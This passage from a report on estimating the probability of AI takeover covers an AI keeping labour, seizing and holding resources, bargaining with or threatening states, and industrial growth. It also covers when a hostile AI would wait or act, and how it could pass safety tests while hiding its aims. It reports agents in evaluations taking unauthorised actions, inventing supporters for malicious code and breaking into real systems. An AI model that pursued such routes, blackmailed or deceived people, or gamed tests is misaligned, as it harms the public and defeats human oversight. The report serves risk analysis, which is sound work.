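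AI Impacts objects that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. Suppose the AI depends on 20 suppliers it can't replace, and each keeps delivering with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 deliver is then about 36%. Each additional supplier the AI needs lowers its chances, whereas each additional site with a copy of the AI raised them, because only one copy had to survive. Stocks of parts would reduce the problem, because a supplier who stops for a month does no harm if the AI has two months' supply.

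Cotra and Lee discuss a stage halfway to AI self-sufficiency, in which people with cameras and earpieces do whatever an AI tells them, so they need no special training. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he expects it to take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be present at every mine and telephone pole. Cotra thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands. A small group of coerced or willing helpers might then be enough, and a takeover attempt could succeed years before AI became self-sufficient.

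The estimator can put both routes into one formula:

R = h + (1 − h) × P(runway > building time)

Here h is the probability that the AI keeps enough human labour for as long as it needs it. The last term is the probability that, if it doesn't keep enough, every input lasts until the AI can replace it. To use invented figures throughout, an early attempt might have an h of 0.3 and a last term of 0.05, which gives an R of about 0.34. A late attempt with the same h might have a last term of 0.95, which gives an R of about 0.97. If h falls to 0.1, R drops to about 0.15 for the early attempt but only to about 0.96 for the late one.

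Both terms are conditional on the AI surviving the counterstrike. An early AI that survived because people never discovered it, or because they feared its threats, has a good chance of keeping its workers for the same reason, so h should be higher than for an average early AI. If it instead survived a shutdown of the power grid, it must already have had its own electricity, but the factories and delivery companies it relied on have probably stopped.

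## Whether the AI could seize resources and keep them productive

H, the last of the four factors, is the probability that the AI holds and expands enough resources to prevail, given that it has survived the counterstrike and kept its supplies. It can still lose at this stage if the rest of the world keeps producing a thousand times as much as the AI does.

That involves three tasks. The AI has to get resources, such as money, computers, hired people, allies, factories and territory. It has to keep them while people try to take them back. And it has to produce with them under attack, faster than people can destroy what it makes:

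H = P(gets enough) × P(keeps it | gets it) × P(produces enough | gets and keeps it)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 gives an H of about 0.39, close to the 0.4 in the first worked example. An early attempt can fail at any of the tasks, but in a hidden build-up the probability of getting enough resources is close to 1, because people have already built the machines and connected the AI to them.

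Trouble with workers and suppliers could lower both R and H, so an estimator can easily count it twice. One way to avoid this is to put the trouble under R if it would stop the AI from running, and under H if the AI would keep running but couldn't grow.

### The AI headquarters

Karnofsky's 2022 essay is mostly about getting resources. His "AI headquarters" is property where AIs can run servers and factories without people shutting them down, and he describes several ways to obtain one. The AIs might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers and buying land. Humans would then officially own the headquarters, and the authorities would have little reason to investigate. The AIs might instead take over a company's servers and fake reports so that the company believed they were still working on its products. Or they might make a deal with a government for a piece of territory.

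The AIs would then expand the headquarters by earning money, buying computers and building factories. Karnofsky thinks they could soon threaten enough damage that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today. People might also notice the AIs gathering resources and breaking some rules, but not realise how far the plan went.

Restricting human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers wouldn't necessarily stop it from seizing resources, because a single escaped copy would find plenty of other machines to rent or break into and few other AIs competing for them.

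Karnofsky's estimate that one developer could run several hundred million copies for a year rests on assumptions from 2022. He took his figures from an earlier report by Cotra. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and that each copy would need about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate, the same hardware could run about 30 million copies instead of 300 million.

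He also expects the copies to earn money and buy more hardware with it, but the hardware might become expensive. Clark writes in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter about AI research, that Patel has argued a chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. If rents rose that far, most of what a copy earned would go toward renting the chip it was already using. An AI that stole its computing power, or controlled the company that owned the chips, wouldn't have this problem.

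For now, AI labour can be very cheap for tasks that AI can do. Clark reports that in one programming test, it cost $251 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to finish a task that the test's designers think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At that rate, 50 weeks of human work would cost about $740 to $6,300. But this was one task with a clear specification. A million extra programmers are useful only if someone can divide the work among them, and a new machine still needs prototypes, a factory and materials. The number of AI copies is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI could physically produce.

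### What AI agents have acquired so far

AI agents have already obtained a few things without permission in tests of their hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such test 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

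In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to support it, but a human maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. So the agents got accounts and passed them on, but failed to persuade the maintainer, whose help they needed.

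AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so an estimator can't apply the rate of ten runs in 122 elsewhere.

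Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model tried to get a phone number to open an account. It tried several ways to raise the money to pay for one and failed, then found a free service instead.

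Anthropic had reached two organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusions. It reports that no model copied itself out of the test environment and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. This is a company's account of its own models, and an outside review was still under discussion at the time.

Researchers have also measured self-replication. In a 2026 experiment that Clark summarises, an AI agent broke into other machines and copied itself onto them, using helper tools that the researchers had built. Its overall success rate was about 37%.

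These incidents are evidence only about acquiring small resources. None of the agents had to keep anything from an owner determined to take it back, and none built anything that could support an independent industry, such as a chip factory. But several took outside resources just to finish a test, which makes it hard to argue that AI systems would never do so unless someone told them to.

### Bargaining with states

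An AI could trade for resources instead of seizing them. In the shelter scenario, a country that is behind in AI might give it land, workers and server farms in exchange for technology. Shulman told Patel that the AI's knowledge might be worth as much as everything else on the planet.

The AI and the government would have little reason to trust each other, but the AI could hand over technology in instalments whose benefits the government could check immediately. Shulman adds that the AI could threaten individual leaders, who may care more about surviving the day than about their country's position in ten years. He also imagines an AI that negotiates far better than any human and has secret information about the people it is dealing with. Patel gave Lyndon Johnson as an example of how thoroughly even a human can mislead others. Johnson convinced segregationist politicians for decades that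 he was on their side and then, as president, did the opposite of what they expected.

The AI might not need many allies if it could make each of them much stronger. Shulman recalls that in the initial fighting of the Iraq wars, American forces inflicted perhaps a hundred casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. An AI that improved an ally's targeting and intelligence could give it a similar advantage before building any new factories. But this assumes that the ally already has modern weapons and that its neighbours don't attack while it is still weak.

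### The conquistadors, and expeditions that failed

Shulman's historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Better weapons let small groups of Spaniards win local battles, but they had far too few men to defeat the whole empire directly. Their victories gave the Aztecs' enemies a force to rally around, and those enemies did most of the fighting. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another and gradually spread across the subcontinent.

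These cases show that a small newcomer can come to rule a large society by exploiting its quarrels, but not how often this works, because people mostly remember the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. In southern Chile, the Mapuche drove the Spanish out of their towns around 1600 and stayed independent for more than two centuries. Even Hernán Cortés had to flee the Aztec capital in 1520 with heavy losses. He took the city the following year, after smallpox had struck it, with the help of a local army many times larger than his own force.

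The conquistadors also had advantages that an AI might lack. Nobody in Mexico could attack Spain, whereas people fighting an AI could attack its data centres. Governments today also know how the alliance ended for the peoples who helped Cortés. But an AI could coordinate thousands of negotiations at once, and its technical lead might become much larger than Spain's. The conquest is a reason to keep the probability of an AI finding allies well above zero, though it doesn't justify a probability near 1.

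Patel also raised Afghanistan and Vietnam, where poor societies with old weapons outlasted the United States. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position in both wars, and that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from suppressing the insurgents. An AI without those limits could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones, and he thinks an uprising against it would fail.

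His answer assumes that the AI already dominates the sky and that the government has surrendered, by which point the AI has done most of what H requires. Before then, an AI trying to hold a hostile region needs people to work for it as well as obey it.

### What a seized factory is worth

A conqueror usually has a reason to spare the population, because much of a region's value comes from the people who work there. An AI with enough robots to do that work wouldn't have this reason, but without them it might gain little beyond the buildings if it lost the workers.

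Workers can flee or deliberately do their jobs badly. Suppliers outside the region can stop deliveries, and the firms that built the machines can refuse to service them. Owners and staff can damage equipment before they leave. Surveillance can show whether a technician is at work, but it is less useful for detecting whether the technician has deliberately set a machine slightly wrong, especially in industries such as chipmaking, where much of the skill is not written down.

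If output falls in a region an AI has seized, the surplus it can invest in growth falls by a larger percentage, because upkeep doesn't fall with output. Suppose a region produces 100 units a year and uses 20 on food, repairs and guards, which leaves 80 for expansion. The AI seizes the region, outside suppliers stop, and only a quarter of the parts still arrive. Output falls by 75%, to 25 units, but upkeep still takes 20, so the surplus falls by 94%, to 5 units. If the region also needs 6 more units' worth of guards, it uses more than it produces.

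An AI would gain much more from factories whose workers all stay on the job than from the same factories taken by force. This favours hidden build-up, in which nobody has a reason to leave. It also favours shelter with a friendly government, but less strongly, though other countries could still cut off that government's imports. In breakout and coercion scenarios, the estimator should assume that seized industry produces only a fraction of its normal output, and state the fraction.

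### How long it would take to match the world

Once the AI has some productive capacity of its own, growth decides how dangerous it becomes. If the AI's capacity and humanity's both grow exponentially, the AI matches humanity after

T = ln(K) / (g − w)

where K is how many times larger humanity's capacity is at the start, g is the AI's net growth rate (after wear and losses to attack) and w is humanity's growth rate.

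Take an AI that starts at 0.1% of world capacity, so K is about 1,000 and ln(K) is about 6.9. Humanity grows by 3% a year. If the AI's capacity doubles every year, its growth rate is ln(2), or about 0.69, and

T = 6.9 / (0.69 − 0.03) ≈ 10 years

Suppose people destroy half of the AI's stock each year. This cancels its yearly doubling, so g falls to zero and the AI slowly drops behind. An AI that doubled every two months would double six times a year. Losing half its stock each year would cancel only one of those doublings, so it would still match the world in about two years.

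| Share of the AI's stock that people destroy each year | Doubling every year | Doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1.7 years |
| 30% | 23 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | Never | 2.0 years |
| 90% | Never | 3.8 years |

The AI's starting size matters much less than its growth rate. An AI that began at 1% of world capacity and doubled yearly would need about 7 years instead of 10. Similarly, a counterstrike that destroyed nine-tenths of an AI's equipment would set it back only about three and a half years if it doubled yearly, and about seven months if it doubled every two months.

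The table probably overstates how well a small AI would withstand attacks. It treats losses as a percentage of the AI's capacity, but a given number of missiles or saboteurs can destroy a roughly fixed amount, however much the AI has. The AI grows only if it builds more each year than people destroy. If it held 0.1% of world capacity and doubled yearly, people could stop its growth by destroying just 0.07% of world capacity a year. If it doubled every two months, they would have to destroy about 0.4% a year. After three doublings without interference, both figures would be eight times as high, so attacks in the first months would set the AI back far more than the same attacks later.

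Matching the world's capacity isn't quite the same as prevailing, either. If only a tenth of the world's industry supported the resistance, the AI could match that tenth much sooner. Humanity's growth rate could also change, rising as countries mobilised or turning negative if the AI was destroying factories too.

### Evidence on doubling times

An industry's doubling time depends on how long its machines take to produce equipment worth as much as themselves. In rich countries, the stock of buildings and machines is worth very roughly three years of output. An economy that reinvested everything would therefore take about two years to double. To double every two months, an industry would have to produce about four times its own value in new equipment each year.

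Robots are multiplying more slowly than this. The industrial robots that factories installed in 2025 amounted to about 12% of those in operation. At that rate, the total would take about six years to double, even if none wore out. Bank of America's forecast for 2026 to 2030 implies that shipments of humanoid robots will double roughly every 13 months, but they start from a tiny base and depend on human-run factories, mines and chipmakers whose own output is growing much more slowly.

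An AI could exceed today's rates, however, because companies buy robots only when they expect a profit, while an AI could put nearly everything into expansion and run its machines day and night. Better software might also get far more work out of the same machines. Clark describes a test at Anthropic in which people using Claude took 181 minutes in August 2025 to get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks. In May 2026 a newer Claude model, working alone, did all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes. The test didn't involve making a robot, though.

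Living things are the best evidence that much faster doubling is physically possible. Shulman mentions engineered organisms that could do physical work or provide computation and would multiply without factories or supply chains. He told Patel that he prefers to emphasise takeover methods that need less new technology, because it is doubtful whether such organisms would work.

Doubling every year seems demanding but imaginable for an industry in which machines do everything from mining to building robots. Doubling every two months would need something that nobody has built. An estimator can assign a probability to each doubling time instead of choosing one. To use invented figures, suppose the AI's industry has a 60% chance of taking longer than two years to double, a 30% chance of taking about a year and a 10% chance of taking a few months. If the AI's chances of producing enough are 5%,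 40% and 95% in those cases, the overall probability is about 25%, and the fast case contributes more than a third of it. Using only the most likely doubling time would give 5%.

### Could well-defended countries hold out?

The growth model treats humanity as a single economy without advanced AI of its own. A dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, centres on whether that is realistic. In the scenario's worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

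Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in this story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in people's buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, early warning of infection by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

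Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position might not attack at all if the attack had a high chance of partly failing, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily. He says these defences would work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local authorities that provide physical security, can't hack every country's defences at once, and doesn't influence public opinion so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

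He thinks people could meet the second condition because software makers with access to AI bug-finders could fix the flaws in critical systems before releasing them. For the third, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and can help them resist manipulation. Equipping everyone in time would be hard, so he would settle for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions.

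Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that these defences could prevent a sudden, total defeat but not a slower one. Even if Consensus-1 couldn't hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by American and Chinese industry. Nobody would have a loyal AI to build the defences with, because in the scenario the leading developers never learn to make AI loyal to anyone, and their AIs absorb or sabotage the competition.

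Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. He also agrees that slower AI progress would leave more time for defence. Buterin says his own arguments are speculative and become stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the leading AI would be. Kokotajlo fears that loyal AIs would lose if they were six months behind. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought a six-month delay seemed manageable because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years.

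Who is right depends partly on whether growth is exponential or faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth speeds up over time, a small lead widens. Suppose two AIs start from the same size, one of them six months before the other. If both double every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as large. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, then when the leader has doubled ten times, the follower has doubled about seven times, and the leader is about eight times as large.

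Defenders with their own AI would also raise w in the growth formula. If their capacity grew at a continuous rate of 50% a year instead of 3%, the AI in the first example, which doubles every year, would need about 36 years to match them instead of 10.

Having several AIs helps only if some of them side with people. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, says that separately developed AIs might all turn out hostile, overthrow humanity together and divide the resources. Davidson asks why they wouldn't also make deals with people. One of them could expose the others in return for a reward. People can back their promises with courts and contracts, but an AI that is breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it. Finnveden thinks such offers are worth making but doubts that people would offer a large share of all future resources, which a very ambitious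 AI might demand. A third participant argued that people couldn't check or enforce any deal with a superintelligence. Offering a reward is therefore most likely to work with an AI that wants something modest and isn't yet far more capable than people.

H is conditional on A, C and R, so its value also depends on how the AI got this far. An AI that survived a counterstrike because no other system could match it probably faces few of the well-defended countries that Buterin describes, so H should be high. If it survived by hiding on a few rented servers, those countries and their AIs may still be intact, and H should be much lower.

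## How to give each scenario a probability

The values of A, C, R and H in the examples so far are made up to show how the calculation works. An estimator can replace them with real estimates by looking at similar past events, asking experts, testing what AI systems can do, or simulating what might happen. Each kind of evidence is relevant to only part of a takeover, so much of the work is deciding how far it applies.

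### Coups and insurgencies

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the current case. No AI takeover has happened before, so the nearest comparisons are people's attempts to seize power.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide register, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the cases that went beyond conspiracy. This report's definition of AI takeover counts hidden action as an attempt, and if the conspiracies are counted too, the success rate falls to 41%. The true rate is probably lower still, because no register can include plots that were abandoned before anyone found out.

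Neither figure is a good estimate of C × R × H. Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced another register in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still update it. They count only attempts by the military or other elites inside the state, and they count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, whereas an AI takeover has to be irreversible. A colonel also begins with soldiers, weapons and an office in the capital, which an AI on rented servers doesn't have. After a coup the farms and power stations usually keep running, so the plotters hardly face the problem that R describes. They also have to defeat only one government, and other countries mostly don't intervene.

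The comparison with coups fits a hidden build-up best, because in that scenario the AI already runs part of the armed forces. Even then, the estimate depends on which coups the estimator chooses, since plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti but in none of 13 in Venezuela.

Insurgents look more like an AI that fights on for years from outside the government. But insurgents live among people who feed and hide them, and they don't need a chip factory. They can also win by making a foreign army tire of the war and go home, but people fighting an AI for control of the world couldn't withdraw. On the other hand, an AI might have strengths that no insurgent has had, such as the ability to copy its best commander. So it's hard to say whether the success rate of insurgencies is too high or too low for H.

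The coup figures are more useful for understanding A. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. About half succeeded. The paper explains that failed plotters face severe punishment, so nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success. The 50% success rate therefore covers only plotters who thought their chances were good enough, and most people who would like to overthrow their government never try.

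### Factor A and the option of waiting

A is a product of four conditional probabilities: that a system is capable, that it has a conflicting aim, that people fail to correct it, and that it decides to act. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, A is 0.06. The first three depend mainly on technical progress, training and supervision. The last depends on what the AI expects to happen afterwards, because an AI that expects to fail may wait. A therefore depends on C, R and H.

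Let s be the AI's own estimate of the chance that an attempt would succeed now, and s′ its estimate for next year. Let d be the chance that people discover, retrain or replace it before then. An AI that cares only about eventually succeeding should wait if

(1 − d) × s′ > s

Suppose s is 0.06 and s′ is 0.3, because the AI expects machines to take over more of industry. If d is 0.4, waiting gives the AI an 18% chance of success, so it waits. If d is 0.9, waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so it acts now and will probably fail. A developer that replaces its models every few months may therefore face more takeover attempts that are each less likely to succeed.

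The AI can also choose never to attempt a takeover. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation at v. It then has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is above v. That threshold might be 0.5 or higher for an AI that has modest aims or that people treat well, and near zero for one that expects its developers to delete it next week.

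These choices affect C, R and H as well as A. Suppose people unknowingly build ten systems that would like to take over. Eight would have a 2% chance of success and two would have a 40% chance, so the average is 9.6%. If only the two strong systems act, a fifth of the hostile systems make an attempt, and 40% of those attempts succeed. The chance that a randomly chosen hostile system takes over is then 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. An estimator who lowered A to a fifth but kept the average success rate would get 0.2 × 0.096, or 1.9%, which is about a quarter of the correct figure.

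One way to avoid this is to estimate C, R and H provisionally, use them to judge which systems would act, and then re-estimate all three for those systems alone. The AI can also misjudge its chances. Among systems with the same real strength, those that overestimate themselves are the most likely to act, so attempts should fail more often than the AIs making them expect. About half of coup plotters were wrong about their chances, though they also had reason to be careful.

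Safety tests give some direct evidence about A. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing their tests, including those for deception and other signs of misaligned aims. Similarly, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. But an AI waiting for a chance to take over would try to behave well in a test.

Suppose an estimator gives a new system a 10% chance of being hostile. A harmless system passes the tests 99% of the time, and a hostile one that is good at hiding passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is hostile is

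(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 8.2%

The test has barely changed the estimate. If a hostile system were so bad at deception that it passed only 10% of the time, the same result would lower the probability to about 1.1%. A good result is therefore stronger evidence about a system too weak to deceive its testers than about one that could plausibly carry out a takeover. The result also covers only one model, while A covers every system that anyone builds before the end date. A system card can reasonably lower A for this year but should lower A for 2045 much less.

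### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Where history and tests leave a wide range of possible values, someone has to judge. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure for doing this that draws on practice in the nuclear industry and elsewhere. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks in which people use AI, though they believe it would also work for loss of control. It has six steps:

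1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, the team combined types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations. They kept a small set that was plausible, had precedents or depended heavily on what AI adds, and included a few new kinds of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage.
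3. Estimate every quantity without AI, using past incidents and other statistics, and have a specialist check the results.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the best current models must still score well below the maximum.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change with AIs of different ability.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

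In the second step, the team keeps splitting a quantity until an expert can estimate it, but stops if a further split would make the expert consider only a few particular routes. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, because multiplying by the probability of an optional step underestimates the scenario's probability.

They tested the check in the third step by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that the check works for cyberattacks, where a specialist knows roughly what to expect, though they tested it on only one reviewer. The check may be less reliable for AI takeovers, because nobody has comparable experience of them.

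In the fifth step, the experts link test results to probabilities. They look at a benchmark task and imagine an AI that can solve it more than nine times in ten, but can solve no harder task that often. They estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with this AI could write a certain kind of malicious program. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating test results to risk.

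The experts follow a protocol called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, and can revise them before someone combines the results. For every quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and such people are rare.

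To save time, Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely tracked those of one of two groups of human experts. The two human groups evidently differed, so the model's agreement with one doesn't show that the model or that group was right.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of results instead of one number, and the spread can be very wide. If an expert thinks A, C, R and H could each be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, their product could be anywhere from 0.01% to 6.25%.

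The procedure needs some changes for takeovers. The third step mostly doesn't apply, since an AI takeover can't happen without AI, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. The number of attackers and attempts becomes A, and the steps of the attack become C, R and H. For R, we might ask an expert on power stations, "If the hardest thing an AI can reliably do is to keep a warehouse running for a month using robots, what is the probability that it could keep a power station running for a year?" The expert could at least start to answer that, but nobody has a benchmark for most of what a takeover requires.

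### What such models leave out

Two of the same researchers later helped to write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

Any model includes only some of the ways things could go wrong, so the workshop's experts thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help compare two safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. Murray and colleagues could have added a "leak" term for routes outside their model, which serves the same purpose as a share for unlisted scenarios, but they set it to zero for simplicity. A takeover estimate needs a nonzero term because its list of scenarios is much less complete.

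Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve the estimate, because it also adds pairs of quantities that might depend on each other. A model with five quantities has ten such pairs, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. The four factors have only six pairs, which is a good reason not to split them into forty steps.

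The tests are another weak point. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they reach the top score, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests underestimate what models can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or a model hid its abilities, every estimate that uses those tests will be too low at once. They expect that if the risk model included the probability of this happening, it would matter more than any other number in the risk model.

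Most models also describe one attack against defenders who never change their behaviour, whereas real defenders react and attackers then change their methods. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agent-based simulation, in which a program represents each participant and lets them respond to one another, might capture some of this. For takeovers, such a simulation could represent an AI spreading between data centres while governments try to find it. But its designers would have to assume how fast the AI spreads and how governments make decisions, so the results would mainly show what those assumptions imply.

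The hardest problem is checking whether the answers are right. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the model is meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of a model separately. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI helps novice hackers, to check one number in a larger model. For takeovers, a power company could test how long a plant runs when software and robots do everything. That would improve the estimate of R, even if nobody can test H.

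An estimator can also change each number within its plausible range and see how much the total moves. Suppose R lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and A between 0.01 and 0.2 (these ranges are invented). Raising R from the bottom of its range to the top increases the total by a quarter, while doing the same with A multiplies it by twenty, so A deserves the extra research. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models as well. If two models give totals of 1% and 10%, but in both faster detection reduces the risk more than anything else, they support the same decision.

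An AI that estimates these probabilities is judging systems similar to itself. As AI systems improve, they may have more reason, or more ability, to give misleading answers. Human experts have biases too, but an AI's mistake about systems like itself could recur in every estimate it makes.

### Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier

Adding a condition to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example concerns Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was also active in the feminist movement. Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011) reports that 85% chose the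 second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Psychologists still argue about the reason. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer more reasonable than it looks. But the effect also appears when nobody sees both statements. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, describes an experiment from July 1982 with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

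Takeover scenarios are full of such reasons. "Two rival powers automate their armies, a crisis begins, and AI systems take over by 2045" can't be more probable than "AI systems take over by 2045", because it is a special case of it, but it may seem easier to believe. An estimator can guard against this mistake by giving the general event a probability before reading any detailed story, and then checking that no special case gets a higher one. Asking for counts instead of probabilities also helps. People make the mistake less often when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers.

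A related error comes from splitting an event into the ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event more probable when its description is unpacked. For example, they tend to give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less probable.

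Someone who gives takeover a probability of 5% as a single question might give five types of scenario 3% each and arrive at 15%. The list may have reminded them of something real, or it may only have made the same possibility easier to picture. They can check which by describing in equal detail the ways an attempt could fail, such as officials cutting the power, a pump breaking with nobody to repair it, or an ally changing sides. If the estimate then falls back to 6%, the increase probably came more from picturing the scenarios than from evidence.

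Long lists of scenarios can also inflate the total probability, as the online post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. People find moderate probabilities reasonable and seldom write down very small ones. If someone lists ten routes to takeover and cautiously gives each 4%, the total is 40%. If each deserved only 0.4%, the total should be 4%, but none of the 4% estimates would have looked absurd on its own.

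### Multiplying cautious guesses

The same preference for moderate numbers can make a chain of steps look far too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and jefftk's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his description of three errors involved. People use the ordinary probability of a later step instead of its probability given that all the earlier ones happened. They forget that there may be another way to reach the same stage. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone who lists enough stages can make the result as small as they like.

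Yudkowsky's main example was the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Multiplying six 50% chances gives less than 2%. But if Trump had got through the first four stages, that would show he was a much stronger candidate than most people thought, so his chances at the fifth would be far above 50%. Yudkowsky adds that people don't adjust enough even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

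His other example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replies that he did use conditional probabilities and that he saw no other likely route to revival. He admits that it's hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75%. He still defends the method, pointing out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that they do better that way than by guessing the total. The comparison is helpful but too favorable to the method, because a business can measure each rate on thousands of visitors.

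A much-discussed case is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest that Open Philanthropy held, and asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They list ten things that must all happen, each conditional on those before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
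| The AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

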